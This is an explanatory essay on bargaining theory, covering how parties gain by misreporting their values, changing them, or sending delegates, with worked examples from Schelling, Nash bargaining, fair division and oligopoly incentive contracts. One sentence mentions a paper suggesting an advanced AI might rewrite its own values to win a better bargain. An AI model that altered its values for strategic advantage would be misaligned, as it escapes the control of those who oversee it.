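# Changing one's own values, or sending a delegate with different ones, to win a larger share

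## Lying about values, changing them, and sending someone else

Parties who want different things can divide something by a fair division procedure or by bargaining until they agree on a split. Either way, the outcome depends on what each party wants, so a party may get more by coming to want something else, or by sending a representative who does.

In *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked several groups of young men and women for the most just way to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who value the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of the vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each piece of either fruit. Of 163 respondents, 82% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, which leaves each man with 800 milligrams. When the researchers told another group that Smith's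 body got only 20 milligrams from each piece, 82% again equalized the vitamin, this time by giving Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith the other 8 and all the avocados.

So Smith gets four more grapefruit for having a worse metabolism. If he wants the vitamin, this doesn't help him, because he gets 400 milligrams instead of 800. But he could gain if the numbers measured how much he likes fruit and he could choose them. With a liking of 50 per piece, he gets 16 pieces, worth 800 to him. If he lowered his liking to 20 before the division, he would get 20 pieces, worth 1,000 by his original liking. At 9.1, another figure from the same survey, he would get 22 pieces, and as his liking approached zero, his share would approach all 24.

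People may not divide fruit that way in practice. At 9.1 milligrams, only 38% of respondents still evened out the vitamin. When Yaari and Bar-Hillel described the same numbers as tastes, meaning the most each man would pay for a pound, only 6% compensated Smith for his drop from 50 to 20, while 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit. Smith gains only under a rule that compensates whoever benefits least from the goods.

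### Three ways to do it

Smith values fruit at 50, but he can enter the division with a value of 20 in three ways. He can misreport, telling whoever divides the fruit that he values it at 20 when he still values it at 50. He can genuinely change his values, so that an honest answer or a taste test gives 20. Or he can keep his values and appoint a delegate, who takes part in the division in his place, acts on the delegate's own likings or pay, which put fruit at 20, and then hands him the fruit. In each case, the 50 represents Smith's original values and the 20 represents the acting values, the ones used in the division.

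People can lie about what they want, but they can hardly change it at will. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an advanced AI system might be able to rewrite its own values to get a better bargain.

The economist Schelling (1956) illustrates this in *An Essay on Bargaining* with a house sale. A buyer values the house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he won't pay more than $16,000. He could simply say so, but a false claim is harder to prove than a true one, which a doctor or an auditor can vouch for. Schelling's answer is to make the claim true. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, so that the house really is worth only $16,000 to him. Schelling points out that the buyer gains nothing this way, because he pays $16,000 for a house that is now worth $16,000 to him.

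This is because moving the business doesn't change the buyer's values. He still wants a short walk to work, and he has made the house worse at giving him one, much as Smith would lose out by ruining his metabolism. Suppose instead that he does change his values, by ceasing to care about the walk, and leaves the business where it is. He then pays $16,000 for a house that still has everything that made it worth $20,000 to him, so by his original values he is $4,000 ahead.

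### The delegate as a way to bind oneself

Schelling's own remedy was to constrain the buyer without changing what he wants. The buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 for a house worth $20,000. Or the buyer could be an agent whose board of directors has authorized $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Either way, if the seller can see the constraint, he has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

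On this account, an agent can help either by carrying instructions that nobody can change in time or by having incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company's threat to go to court is more believable than a driver's, because the company has a reputation to protect for future accidents.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, discusses delegation under its own heading and illustrates it with a small game between two players, Column and Row. Column moves first and picks I or II. Row sees this choice and then picks i or ii. A third person has no say at first but also receives a payoff.

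| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| Row answers i | Row 5, Column 3, third person 2 | Row 0, Column 2, third person 1 |
| Row answers ii | Row 0, Column 4, third person 1 | Row 1, Column 5, third person 0 |

If Row makes his own move, he answers I with i (5 against 0) and II with ii (1 against 0). Column can work this out, so she picks II and gets 5, and Row gets 1. Row would like to announce that he will answer i no matter what, but once Column has picked II, he does better by breaking his word. So he irrevocably hands his move to the third person, who does better with i whatever Column does. Column now gets 3 from I and 2 from II, so she picks I, and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to pay the third person's 2 himself, he keeps 3, compared with the 1 he would get by deciding for himself.

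Schelling saw a weakness in arrangements like the bet. The seller can offer a modest sum to call it off to the other bettor, who has reason to accept because otherwise the house sells for $16,000 and he collects nothing. A binding promise to a third party is therefore useful only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach.

### Rules, and the tests people put them to

A division rule is a procedure that takes each party's values and returns who gets what. One such rule evens out the vitamin, and another gives each item to whoever values it most. An arbitrator may apply the rule, but a rule can also describe where bargaining ends up without an arbitrator. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, took up the 1956 idea and modelled bargainers who can hold out only because they lose something by backing down. As that loss becomes very large, the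 model predicts a single outcome, which economists call the Kalai solution, in which the two sides' gains stand in a fixed proportion.

A rule is strategyproof, or truthful, if no party can get a result it truly values more by misreporting its values, whatever the others report. Cutting every piece of fruit in half is strategyproof because nobody's report affects the division. Dividing the fruit so that the parties like their shares equally is not, because Smith does better by reporting 20.

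Two tests of fairness are proportionality and envy-freeness. A share is proportional if its owner values it at 1/n of the whole or more, where n is the number of parties, so each of three heirs must get what that heir considers at least a third. A division is envy-free if no party prefers another's share to its own. An heir with a proportional third can still envy a brother who, in her view, got half. Bu, Song and Tao (2021) note in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that when there are only two parties and nothing is thrown away, a division is proportional if and only if it is envy-free.

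Much of this vocabulary comes from the study of cake cutting. A cake is any divisible resource whose parts may be worth different amounts to different parties, such as a strip of coast where one family wants the beach and another the harbour. Mathematicians draw the cake as the line from 0 to 1 and each party's values as a curve above it. The area under the curve over any stretch of the line is what that stretch is worth to the party. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2013), in *Truth, justice, and cake cutting*, were the first to look for rules that divide a cake both truthfully and fairly.

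Menon and Larson (2017), in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting*, also rescale the curves so that the whole cake is worth 1 to everybody. This normalization takes away the trick that Smith has used so far. If the rule gives each man the same fraction of what the whole shipment is worth to him, Smith gets 4 grapefruit and all the avocados whether he likes fruit at 50 or at 20. But if Smith, like Jones, came to want grapefruit almost to the exclusion of avocados, the same rule would give him nearly 6 grapefruit. He would still get all the avocados, since Jones has no use for them, so he would have almost 18 pieces instead of 16.

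The last term, observability, is how far the other side can see a party's acting values or a delegate's instructions. A seller who doesn't know about the $16,000 limit has no reason to give way to it. Schelling counted what each side knows about the other's values among the important characteristics of any game. It also matters which side has the knowledge. The liar in *Lying in negotiations* exploits a bargaining rule only because he knows what his opponent wants and his opponent doesn't know what the liar wants.

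### One formula

Write *u* for a party's original values, *v* for the rival's values and *f* for the division rule, so that *f(u, v)* is the share the party gets when those values go in. The party picks acting values *u′* to make

*u(f(u′, v))*

as large as possible. It reads from the inside out. The acting values go into the rule together with the rival's, a share comes out, and the party values that share by what it wanted to begin with. For Smith under the first rule, *u* is 50 a piece and *u′* is 20 a piece, *f(u′, v)* is 8 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and *u(f(u′, v))* is 1,000. Had he entered with his own values he would have had *u(f(u, v))*, which is 800. His gain is 200.

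The rule returns the same 20 pieces whether Smith lied about his values, changed them, or sent a cousin who is lukewarm about fruit, because it receives the same two sets of values each time. Menon and Larson define strategyproofness with the same expression in different letters: *u(f(u, v))* must be at least *u(f(u′, v))*. So under a strategyproof rule, a genuine change of values gains no more than a lie does, as long as the rival's values stay the same.

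The last condition, that rivals stay fixed, is a strong one. If the buyer mails a letter binding them to $16,000, the seller mails one binding them to $19,000, and the letters cross, there is no sale. More broadly, *f* can stand for the outcome of a game after the other players have reacted to the acting values. *What to Maximize If You Must* proves that, in almost every game and for almost every way of distorting a player's real payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player because of how the opponents respond.

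Lying about one's values, changing them and sending a delegate with different ones differ partly in whether others can detect them. A test of someone's actual tastes would expose a lie, but a person who has changed his values would pass. To object to the change, others would have to know what he liked before and have a reason to care. Someone who sends a delegate usually wants the other side to know the delegate's instructions, because secret instructions don't work as a commitment.

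The other is who decides what happens to the share afterwards. The liar takes home 20 pieces and still values them at 50 each. The changed man takes home the same 20 pieces but values them at 20 each, and he may let them rot or swap them for something he would once have thought worthless. If he does, nobody uses the share in the way that made it worth 1,000. A delegate's employer gets the fruit back only if the delegate behaves. Economists have tended to treat that problem separately from commitment, but *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* combines them in the case of a seller who must control her intermediary while using him to gain an advantage over the buyer.

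### Which values measure the gain

Gain means gain by the party's original values, because those values are its only reasons when it decides whether to lie about them, change them or send a delegate. Schelling used the same standard when he wrote that winning a conflict means gaining by one's own value system rather than beating the adversary.

Measuring by the new values would make gain far too easy. Suppose Smith taught himself to value each piece of fruit at 500. The rule that evens out liking would give Jones all 12 grapefruit and leave Smith the avocados. Smith would value his share at 6,000, up from 800, despite losing four grapefruit. Anyone could gain this way without a rival or a division, just by learning to love what they have.

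We can, however, use the new values to judge whether the changed party would want the old share back. Smith at 20 would not, since he values his 20 pieces at 400 and the old 16 at 320. A man who went the other way, from 20 up to 50, would get 16 pieces instead of 20 and would regret the change by both his old values and his new ones.

Bu and colleagues explicitly use the parties' reported values to check whether a division is proportional or envy-free, and their true values to check whether a misreport benefits the party who makes it. The same split can therefore look fair by the first measure and lopsided by the second. When Smith acts on 20, he and Jones get 400 each. Measured by Smith's original liking, he gets 1,000 and Jones gets 400, down from 800 before Smith did anything.

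### Ann and Ben's estate

Ann and Ben have inherited an orchard and a lake, and the will doesn't specify who gets what. They can divide each in any proportion, and equal-sized parts of the same property are equally good. Each heir has 100 points to spread over the two. Ann gives the orchard 70 and the lake 30, while Ben gives each 50. If Ann gets a fraction *x* of the orchard and *y* of the lake, her share is worth 70*x* + 30*y* to her, and the rest is worth 50(1 − *x*) + 50(1 − *y*) to Ben. A quarter of the orchard, for instance, is worth 17.5 points to Ann and 12.5 to Ben.

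The estate is not strictly a cake, because the shore fixes the boundary between the orchard and the lake. On a cake, as Bu and colleagues explain, a party can also misreport where along the line its values change, and so change what counts as a separate good. Normalization also rules out what Smith tried first, because neither heir can claim to care more about everything. Ann can only change how her 100 points are split between the orchard and the lake, whether by lying, changing her values or sending a delegate. Whatever split she chooses, her gain is still measured by her original values, as 70*x* + 30*y*.

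## A tough negotiator sent to split a sum

Suppose the estate also holds $100 in cash, and Ann and Ben get none of it until they agree on a split. Economists often predict the result with a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. For each possible split, the rule multiplies the two parties' gains compared with having no deal. The split with the largest product is called the Nash bargaining solution.

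Nash proved that this is the only rule with the following four properties, which *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel 2009) restates. The rule never picks an outcome when another would be better for both parties. It treats the parties alike when their positions are alike. It gives the same answer if we double all of one party's numbers, or if the parties lose an option they wouldn't have chosen anyway.

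Because of the doubling property, the trick that Smith used with the fruit doesn't work here. If Ann claims to care half as much about every dollar, every product halves, so the same split still has the largest product. Under Nash's rule, the split depends on how quickly each party's interest in money falls as it gets more. Suppose that *x* dollars are worth √*x* to Ann and *x* to Ben. Ann would swap an even chance at the whole $100 for a sure $25, because the gamble is worth 5 to her on average and √25 is 5. Ben would want a sure $50 for the same gamble. Economists call Ann risk-averse and Ben risk-neutral.

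If Ann gets *x* dollars, the product is √*x* times (100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 33.3. More generally, if Ann values her dollars with the exponent *a* (for her, 0.5) and Ben values his with the exponent *b* (for him, 1), Ann gets

100*a* / (*a* + *b*)

dollars. The closer an exponent is to 0, the more cautious the party.

Ann's caution costs her money because she is less willing to risk having no deal. At an even split, she would accept about a 1% risk of losing everything to get one more dollar, while Ben would accept about 2%, so he can hold out longer. As his share grows, he has more to lose. When he gets $66.70 and Ann gets $33.30, both would accept a risk of about 1.5% for another dollar. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a general version in 1981. According to *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), they showed that a party does better against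 a more risk-averse opponent under both Nash's rule and a rival rule by Kalai and Smorodinsky.

Ann can therefore gain by sending a risk-neutral delegate, which raises *a* from 0.5 to 1 and her share from $33.30 to $50. She could get the same $50 by becoming risk-neutral herself, but she would then give it up for an even chance of $101, a gamble she originally valued at about $25. If she sends a delegate, she receives the $50 and keeps her original attitude to risk.

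### When both sides choose

Ann's share rises with *a* whatever *b* is. If nobody can credibly claim to be bolder than risk-neutral, each side does best with an exponent of 1 regardless of the other side's choice, which economists call a dominant choice. If both sides choose 1, each gets $50.

Kıbrıs credits this result to Kannai (1977) and to Crawford and Varian (1979). In their terms, a party should declare the least concave utility function available. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and it is concave if each extra dollar adds no more to that number than the one before. Kannai also covered the division of several goods, provided everybody knows how each party ranks the possible bundles and only their attitudes to risk are in doubt.

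Ben loses $16.70 and can't get it back by lying or by sending someone else, because he was already risk-neutral. Gómez (2003) points out in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* that the result is biased towards the more cautious party, who has more room to exaggerate their boldness. The Nash solution favours the bolder party when both are honest. When both act strategically, the cash is split evenly, as it would be under a rule that ignored attitudes to risk and so gave no one a reason to lie about them. The economist Rasmusen's model also produces an even split, but for a different reason. In his model toughness makes a breakdown more likely, and whoever has the bigger share has less reason to be tough because they would lose more from a breakdown.

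The even split depends on the parties claiming to be no more than risk-neutral. Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie about their tastes would claim only cautious ones, so he also lets the parties claim to enjoy risk. When the two claimed appetites for risk are too strong together, Nash's formula no longer works properly, and in Gómez's model a coin toss decides who gets everything.

Gómez's worked example has the same numbers as Ann and Ben's. Honest bargaining gives the cautious party a third, and cautious claims lead to an even split. With risk-loving claims, the cautious party can end up with anything from a quarter to a half. The range has these limits because Ann finds the coin toss as good as a sure $25 and Ben finds it as good as a sure $50, so neither would settle for less.

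It now matters who commits first. Suppose Ben sends a delegate who enjoys gambling so much that he values a sure $75 no more than an even chance at $100. Nash's rule gives every party at least half of what it claims the whole sum is worth, which for this delegate means at least $75. Ann can take the other $25 or toss a coin for the whole $100, and she is no better off tossing. If she had committed first, she could have limited Ben to $50.

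If both do this at once, Ann's delegate needs at least $50 and Ben's needs at least $75, so the delegates toss the coin. Neither side gains by sending someone softer. But by their own values, Ann would have been just as happy with $25 and Ben with $50, so the toss wastes the equivalent of $25.

Burtraw (1993), in *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*, also started from a model with many possible outcomes. He assumed that principals, the people who send delegates, don't always convey their instructions exactly. Delegates then sometimes fail to agree and go to something like arbitration. As the errors shrink towards zero, only one of the many outcomes remains.

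### Paying for toughness

Ann doesn't have to find a delegate with the right tastes, because she can pay a delegate in a way that makes him tough. In *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining*, Kirstein (2009) studied a contract that gives a risk-neutral delegate a share of whatever he wins and a fixed reward if the talks fail.

Suppose Ann offers her delegate 12% of whatever he wins, or $9 if there is no deal. He would then rather fail than accept less than $75, because 12% of $75 is $9. Nash's rule splits the remaining $25 evenly, so he wins $87.50. He keeps $10.50 and Ann gets $77. Ben accepts $12.50 because he would get nothing without a deal.

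Kirstein's best contract goes further. If the delegate could earn $10 elsewhere, Ann should offer him 10% of whatever he wins, or $10 if he fails to reach a deal. He then has no reason to accept less than the full $100, of which Ann would keep $90. But neither he nor Ben would gain anything from reaching a deal, so a milder contract looks safer. As with Schelling's house buyer, these contracts work only if the other side can see them.

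Kirstein suggests that his results might help explain why estate agents work for a commission of about 6%. But his formula implies that a commission makes no difference unless the delegate is also rewarded if the talks fail. Without that reward, he splits the $100 evenly whether his commission is 6% or 60%. In *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, Kirstein (2024) again recommends a small share and a high reward for failure, and adds that the delegate's bargaining skill doesn't affect the best contract.

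A delegate can also help without being tougher than the principal on average. Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, build on earlier work by Konrad and Thum about delegates whose preferences nobody can predict. Suppose Ben makes Ann one take-it-or-leave-it offer from $100, and she would accept $40. If he knows this, he offers $40. But suppose she sends a delegate who is equally likely to insist on at least $30 or at least $50. Ben can offer $50 and be sure of keeping $50, or offer $30 and have an even chance of keeping $70, which is worth $35 on average. He therefore offers $50. Lamprecht and Thum apply this to two parties paying jointly for something that benefits both. The parties always reach a deal, but they provide less of the shared good than would be best for them together.

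Delegates may also know more than the people they represent. Kosterina's *Delegated Bargaining* (2021) models a diplomat who knows better than the president what a treaty will cost to carry out. The diplomat accepts lower offers than the president would, but turns down treaties that would cost too much. This can help the president, but only in the early stages of the talks.

### When caution pays

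The deals discussed so far carried no risk. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that caution can be an advantage when a deal might leave a party worse off than no deal would.

Suppose Ann has $25 in savings and is bargaining with Ben over the odds in a draw. The winner gets $100, and if Ben wins, Ann also loses $20 of her savings. Nash's rule would give Ann a 58% chance of winning if she were risk-neutral, and about 65% if she valued her total money by its square root. Roth and Rothblum explain that a cautious party needs better terms before it will agree to such a risk. A bold delegate would therefore get Ann worse odds here than she could get herself.

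The economist Osborne found something similar in a model where each side waits for the other to give in. In that model, a bargainer may want to look more cautious than he is.

### Several goods

Ann and Ben can also lie about which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) asked what happens when two parties divide several goods and each chooses which utilities to declare. He looked for Nash equilibria, pairs of choices in which neither party can gain by changing only its own.

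One can find such equilibria by imagining a market in which both parties have the same budget and each good is priced so that everything sells when each party buys what it truly likes best. Sobel proved that any division this market can produce is also an equilibrium outcome of the bargaining, even though both parties may be lying about what they like.

In the estate example, Ann puts 70 of her 100 points on the orchard and Ben splits his evenly between the orchard and the lake. If each property is priced at 50 and each heir has a budget of 50, Ann buys the orchard and Ben takes the lake. To reach the same result by bargaining, both declare the prices as their values. By those values, all splits that give each of them 50 points are equally good, so the bargaining rule leaves a tie, which their proposals settle. In Kıbrıs's version, each party proposes a complete division, and the average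 of the proposals takes effect if it is one of the tied divisions.

Neither can do better by declaring something else. Nash's rule gives Ben at least half of what he says the estate is worth, so Ann can get at most 50 points' worth by his declared values. The best bundle she can get within that limit is the orchard, which is worth 70 to her. Ann's declaration limits Ben in the same way.

Other prices also give an equilibrium. If the orchard costs 70 and the lake 30, Ben buys the lake and spends his remaining 20 on two sevenths of the orchard. His share is worth about 64 to him. Ann takes the rest of the orchard, which is worth 50 to her. Here Ann tells the truth and Ben copies her, the reverse of the first equilibrium. Ben would prefer a second lake to a piece of the orchard, which is why Sobel's theorem concerns a "constrained" market, where nobody can plan to buy more of a good than exists.

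In both cases, each heir gets at least 50 points by their true values, which is a proportional share, and no other division would help one without hurting the other. So bargaining can still lead to a fair and efficient result when both sides are free to misreport. Parties who actually change their values or send delegates can reach the same outcome, as long as the original parties' wishes settle the tie.

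Kıbrıs extended the theorem to parties who each own some of every good and keep what they own if the talks fail. The market then starts from what they own instead of from equal budgets. The result holds for any number of parties and for any bargaining rule that, judged by the declared values, is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than having no deal. Both the true and the declared utilities must be concave.

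He also proved a converse, though only for equilibria in which everyone declares linear utilities, meaning that each extra unit of a good is worth as much as the one before. With two parties, every such equilibrium is a market outcome. With three or more, the same holds if everyone prefers any bundle containing some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. If two parties declared different relative values, an efficient rule would leave one of them without some good. That party could do better by telling the truth, because it would then get a bundle at least as good as the one it brought.

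Gómez notes, citing Sobel's work, that there are also equilibria in which the parties declare curved utilities. The theorem doesn't guarantee that these equilibria produce market outcomes, so Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could limit the parties to declaring linear utilities.

### When both sides lose by delegating

Jones, in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (1989), considers two parties who choose delegates to bargain for them. In the main case, each party sends someone whose tastes differ from their own, unless the two parties have identical tastes. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both do worse than if they had bargained in person.

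This can't happen in the market equilibria of Sobel and Kıbrıs, because those are efficient by the parties' true values. The difference may be that two delegates with the same linear values are indifferent among many divisions, so the principals' true values can determine which one is chosen, while delegates with definite tastes of their own settle on whatever is efficient for them.

Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, gives a numerical example. Two nations each divide their resources between something only they enjoy, such as health care, and something both enjoy, such as cutting carbon emissions. In each nation, a principal picks a citizen to negotiate. The principals have the same tastes, and each would ideally keep 20% of their nation's resources for health care.

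| | Share each nation spends on cutting emissions | Value to each principal |
|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | 80% | 1.278 |
| Principals bargain in person | 90% | 1.340 |
| Delegates bargain, but principals decide if talks fail | 86% | 1.327 |
| Delegates bargain, and also decide if talks fail | 75% | 1.223 |

Without bargaining, each nation ignores how its emission cuts benefit the other, so both cut too little. Bargaining in person fixes this. But each principal can do better by sending someone who cares less about emissions, since such a delegate concedes less. When the principals still decide what happens if bargaining fails, they send delegates who would ideally keep 28% for health care, and some of the benefit of bargaining disappears.

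Delegates do more damage when they also decide what happens if the talks fail. A delegate who cares little about emissions would cut them very little after a breakdown. That makes a breakdown worse for the other side, so it concedes more to avoid one. Both principals now send people who would keep 50% for health care, and both end up worse off than if they had never negotiated. Segendorff compares this to the prisoners' dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

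In Segendorff's second model, the principals can choose how much power to give their delegates, and they choose to give them full power.

Chatterjee and Saha (2013), in *Bilateral delegation in wage and employment bargaining in monopoly*, found a similar effect in wage talks. When both sides delegate, the sum to be divided shrinks so much that they can't both gain.

### Delegates who are too tough to include

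These models all require both sides to agree. In a legislature, a majority can act without the other members, so a tough delegate risks being left out. *Strategic delegation and voting rules* (Harstad 2010) combines this risk with the bargaining advantage of a tough delegate.

In his model, many districts each elect a delegate, who may be more or less keen on a public project than the district's voters. One randomly chosen delegate assembles a majority, and its members bargain over whether to go ahead with the project and who pays. Districts outside the majority pay the highest tax allowed and get no compensation.

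Bargaining gives every member of the majority the same gain, measured by the delegates' own values, except that the organizer gets more. If a delegate values the project at a dollar more than his voters do, his district pays a dollar more. But the organizer chooses the most enthusiastic delegates for the majority, because they need the least persuading. So a district that sends a less enthusiastic delegate pays less if he is included, but he is less likely to be included.

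Harstad shows that the kind of delegate districts send depends on the size of the required majority. If nearly everyone must agree, most districts will be included anyway, and there are few outsiders to tax. Districts then send delegates who are less enthusiastic than their voters, as Schelling would predict. If a small majority is enough, being left out is likely and costly, so districts tend to send more enthusiastic delegates. Higher taxes on outsiders have the same effect.

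The choice of delegate also depends on how much the voters favour the project. A district that strongly favours it is likely to be included in any case, so it can send a less enthusiastic delegate. As a result, in equilibrium all the delegates are equally keen before chance events change anyone's mind, however much their voters differ.

If voters represented themselves, unanimity would be the best rule in this model, because a smaller majority would approve projects without considering the harm to everyone else. With elected delegates, unanimity encourages voters to send people who block projects that the voters themselves would want. The best rule is therefore a smaller majority, where the two errors cancel out. Harstad thinks the European Union arguably fits this pattern. The Council, which typically needs unanimity or a large majority, has a reputation for resisting change, while the Commission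 and the Parliament decide by simple majority and seem more open to it.

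## Two firms that pay their managers for sales

In bargaining, a tough delegate may lose a deal for his side. Two firms in the same market don't need each other's agreement, because each decides for itself how much to make and what to charge. But an owner may still gain by letting someone with different aims make those decisions.

Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, gives the example of a firm that has a market to itself while another considers entering. Once the newcomer is in, the old firm earns more by sharing the market than by fighting over it, so a newcomer that expects the old firm to pursue profit will enter. But if the newcomer expects the old firm's managers to fight anyway, it stays out, and the owners keep the whole market without a fight.

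Vickers applied the idea to firms that are already competing, as did Fershtman and Judd in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) and Sklivas in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987). In their models, owners want only profit but can pay their managers partly for sales.

### Ann's bonus

Suppose Ann and Ben each own a firm, and both firms make the same product. After costs, each unit brings in 30 − *Q* dollars, where *Q* is the number of units the two firms make together. Each firm picks its output without seeing the other's choice, which economists call Cournot competition.

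If Ann makes *a* units and Ben makes *b*, her profit is *a*(30 − *a* − *b*), which is largest when *a* = (30 − *b*)/2. Ben's best output is (30 − *a*)/2. Both conditions hold only when each makes 10 units. The price is then $10, and each earns $100.

Ann would earn more if Ben made less. She could announce that she will make 15 units, and if Ben believed her, he would do best to make 7.5. But he has no reason to believe her, because if he did make 7.5, she would earn more by making 11.25 than by making 15.

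So Ann hires a manager and makes his pay rise with the firm's profit plus *s* dollars for every unit he sells. He acts as if each unit brought in *s* dollars more than it does, and his best output is (30 + *s* − *b*)/2. If Ben can see the contract, the two outputs become

*a* = 10 + 2*s*/3 and *b* = 10 − *s*/3.

Each $3 added to the bonus leads Ann's manager to make two more units and Ben to make one fewer. With a bonus of *s* dollars, the price falls to 10 − *s*/3 and Ann's profit is (10 + 2*s*/3)(10 − *s*/3), which is largest when *s* is 7.5. Her manager then makes 15 units and Ben makes 7.5. The price is $7.50, Ann earns $112.50 and Ben earns $56.25.

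The bonus needn't cost Ann anything, because she can cut the manager's fixed salary until his total pay matches what he could earn elsewhere. Ann's original values count only profit, and by those values she has gained $12.50. She would earn the same $112.50 if she ran the firm herself and had come to value each sale at an extra $7.50, as long as Ben knew it.

### When Ben does the same

Ben can hire a manager too. If he pays a bonus of *t* dollars, Ann's best bonus is (30 − *t*)/4, and his best bonus depends on hers in the same way. They each pay a $6 bonus. Each manager makes 12 units, the price falls to $6, and each owner earns $72.

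The table shows what happens if each owner can pay either $6 a unit or nothing.

| | Ben pays no bonus | Ben pays $6 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pays no bonus | Ann $100, Ben $100 | Ann $64, Ben $112 |
| Ann pays $6 a unit | Ann $112, Ben $64 | Ann $72, Ben $72 |

Ann earns more by paying the bonus, both when Ben doesn't pay one ($112 instead of $100) and when he does ($72 instead of $64). The same is true for Ben, so both pay it, and each earns $72 instead of the $100 they would have earned if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Segendorff found between nations that send delegates to negotiate over emissions. Here the customers benefit, because they get 24 units at $6 each instead of 20 at $10. Sklivas concluded that delegation brings firms that choose quantities closer to perfect competition, where the price would fall to cost.

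The dilemma depends on owners setting their managers' pay without bargaining. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let owners and managers bargain over the contract, and find that owners may then keep profit as the firm's only goal.

### Firms that compete on price

Sklivas found the opposite for firms that choose prices. Suppose Ann and Ben sell similar but not identical products. Each firm sells 30 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's. Prices are again net of cost. Without managers, each owner charges $10, sells 20 units and earns $200.

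A sales bonus would now hurt Ann, because her manager would cut the price to sell more and Ben would cut his price in response. She should fine her manager for each sale. A fine of a little under $2 leads him to charge $11. If Ben kept his price at $10, Ann would sell 18 units and earn $198, less than without the fine. But Ben's best response to $11 is to raise his own price to $10.25, so Ann sells 18.25 units and earns $200.75.

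Ben gains even more than Ann, earning about $210. If each owner imposes the fine that suits them best, each firm charges about $10.91 and each owner earns about $208. Customers pay higher prices as a result. In Sklivas's terms, the firms now behave more as if they were colluding.

The sign changes because Ben responds differently to changes in output and in price. When Ann's firm produces more, his best response is to produce less, so she wants an aggressive manager. When her firm raises its price, his best response is to raise his, so she wants a gentle one.

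### Public contracts that hold output down

Firms that choose quantities could also escape the dilemma with more elaborate contracts. The most Ann and Ben can earn together is $225, by making 15 units between them. Suppose each owner pays a manager only for making 7.5 units, or for matching the rival's output if that is higher. If Ben then switched to a more aggressive contract, Ann's manager would produce as many units as Ben's. With equal outputs, neither owner can earn more than the $112.50 they already get at 7.5 units each, so neither gains by switching.

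With these particular contracts, both managers could also end up at some higher output, each matching the other. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that public contracts can avoid this flaw. With such contracts, any outcome that is Pareto optimal for the owners, meaning that no other outcome would help one without hurting the other, can become the only equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats.

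*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* reaches a similar result when the owners can renegotiate their contracts before the managers start. The owners can then coordinate on any profit from the ordinary delegation outcome, here $72 each, up to the joint maximum. Visible contracts can therefore lead to a price war or a cartel, depending on what the owners can write into them.

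### When the contract is secret

Suppose Ben can't see what Ann pays her manager. He makes 10 units whatever the contract contains, because he can't respond to terms he doesn't know. A manager with a $7.50 bonus would then make 13.75 units, and Ann would earn about $86 instead of $100.

If Ben assumed that Ann pays the bonus and made only 7.5 units, Ann could quietly drop the bonus, have her manager make 11.25 units, and earn about $127. Ben can work this out, so he has no reason to assume she pays it. The only stable outcome is the original one, in which each firm makes 10 units.

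Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts don't commit anyone if the owner and the manager have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing someone, such as getting him to work hard. Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that an owner includes for ordinary reasons may also commit the manager. For example, if costs vary for reasons the manager can't control, Ann may pay him for sales to spare him the risk. Ben can guess this without seeing the contract, and he can expect her to keep the term because she has her own reason for it.

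Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe situations where hidden delegation helps even though the players could act for themselves. The benefit depends on whether the delegate follows incentives or instructions, whether the situation can repeat, and how likely the other side is to find out.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, show how this can happen when the other side sees that someone has hired a delegate but doesn't see the contract. In their example, Ann can offer Ben either $1 or $5 out of $6, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. Ben would accept $1, so Ann offers $1. Suppose Ben can instead hire a lawyer on one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the lawyer only for refusing $1 or accepting $5, and the weak one pays for accepting either offer.

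If Ann could read a tough contract, she would offer $5. If she sees only that Ben has a lawyer, she has to guess whether the lawyer's contract is tough or weak. Offering $5 leaves her with $1 for certain. Offering $1 leaves her with $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, so she offers $1 if she thinks the chance of a weak contract is above one in five. In one kind of equilibrium, Ben doesn't hire a lawyer because Ann would assume that any lawyer's contract was probably weak. In the other, she assumes that the contract is tough, and Ben hires a lawyer with a tough contract and gets $5.

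Koçkesen and Ok find Ann's assumption in the case without a lawyer unreasonable. A weak lawyer would accept the same offers Ben would, so Ben has no reason to pay for one. If he has hired a lawyer, Ann should conclude that the lawyer is tough. The argument works as long as the lawyer's fee and the cost of hiring him total less than $4, the difference between the two offers. Koçkesen and Ok extend it to a large class of games in which players move in turn and only one side can delegate.

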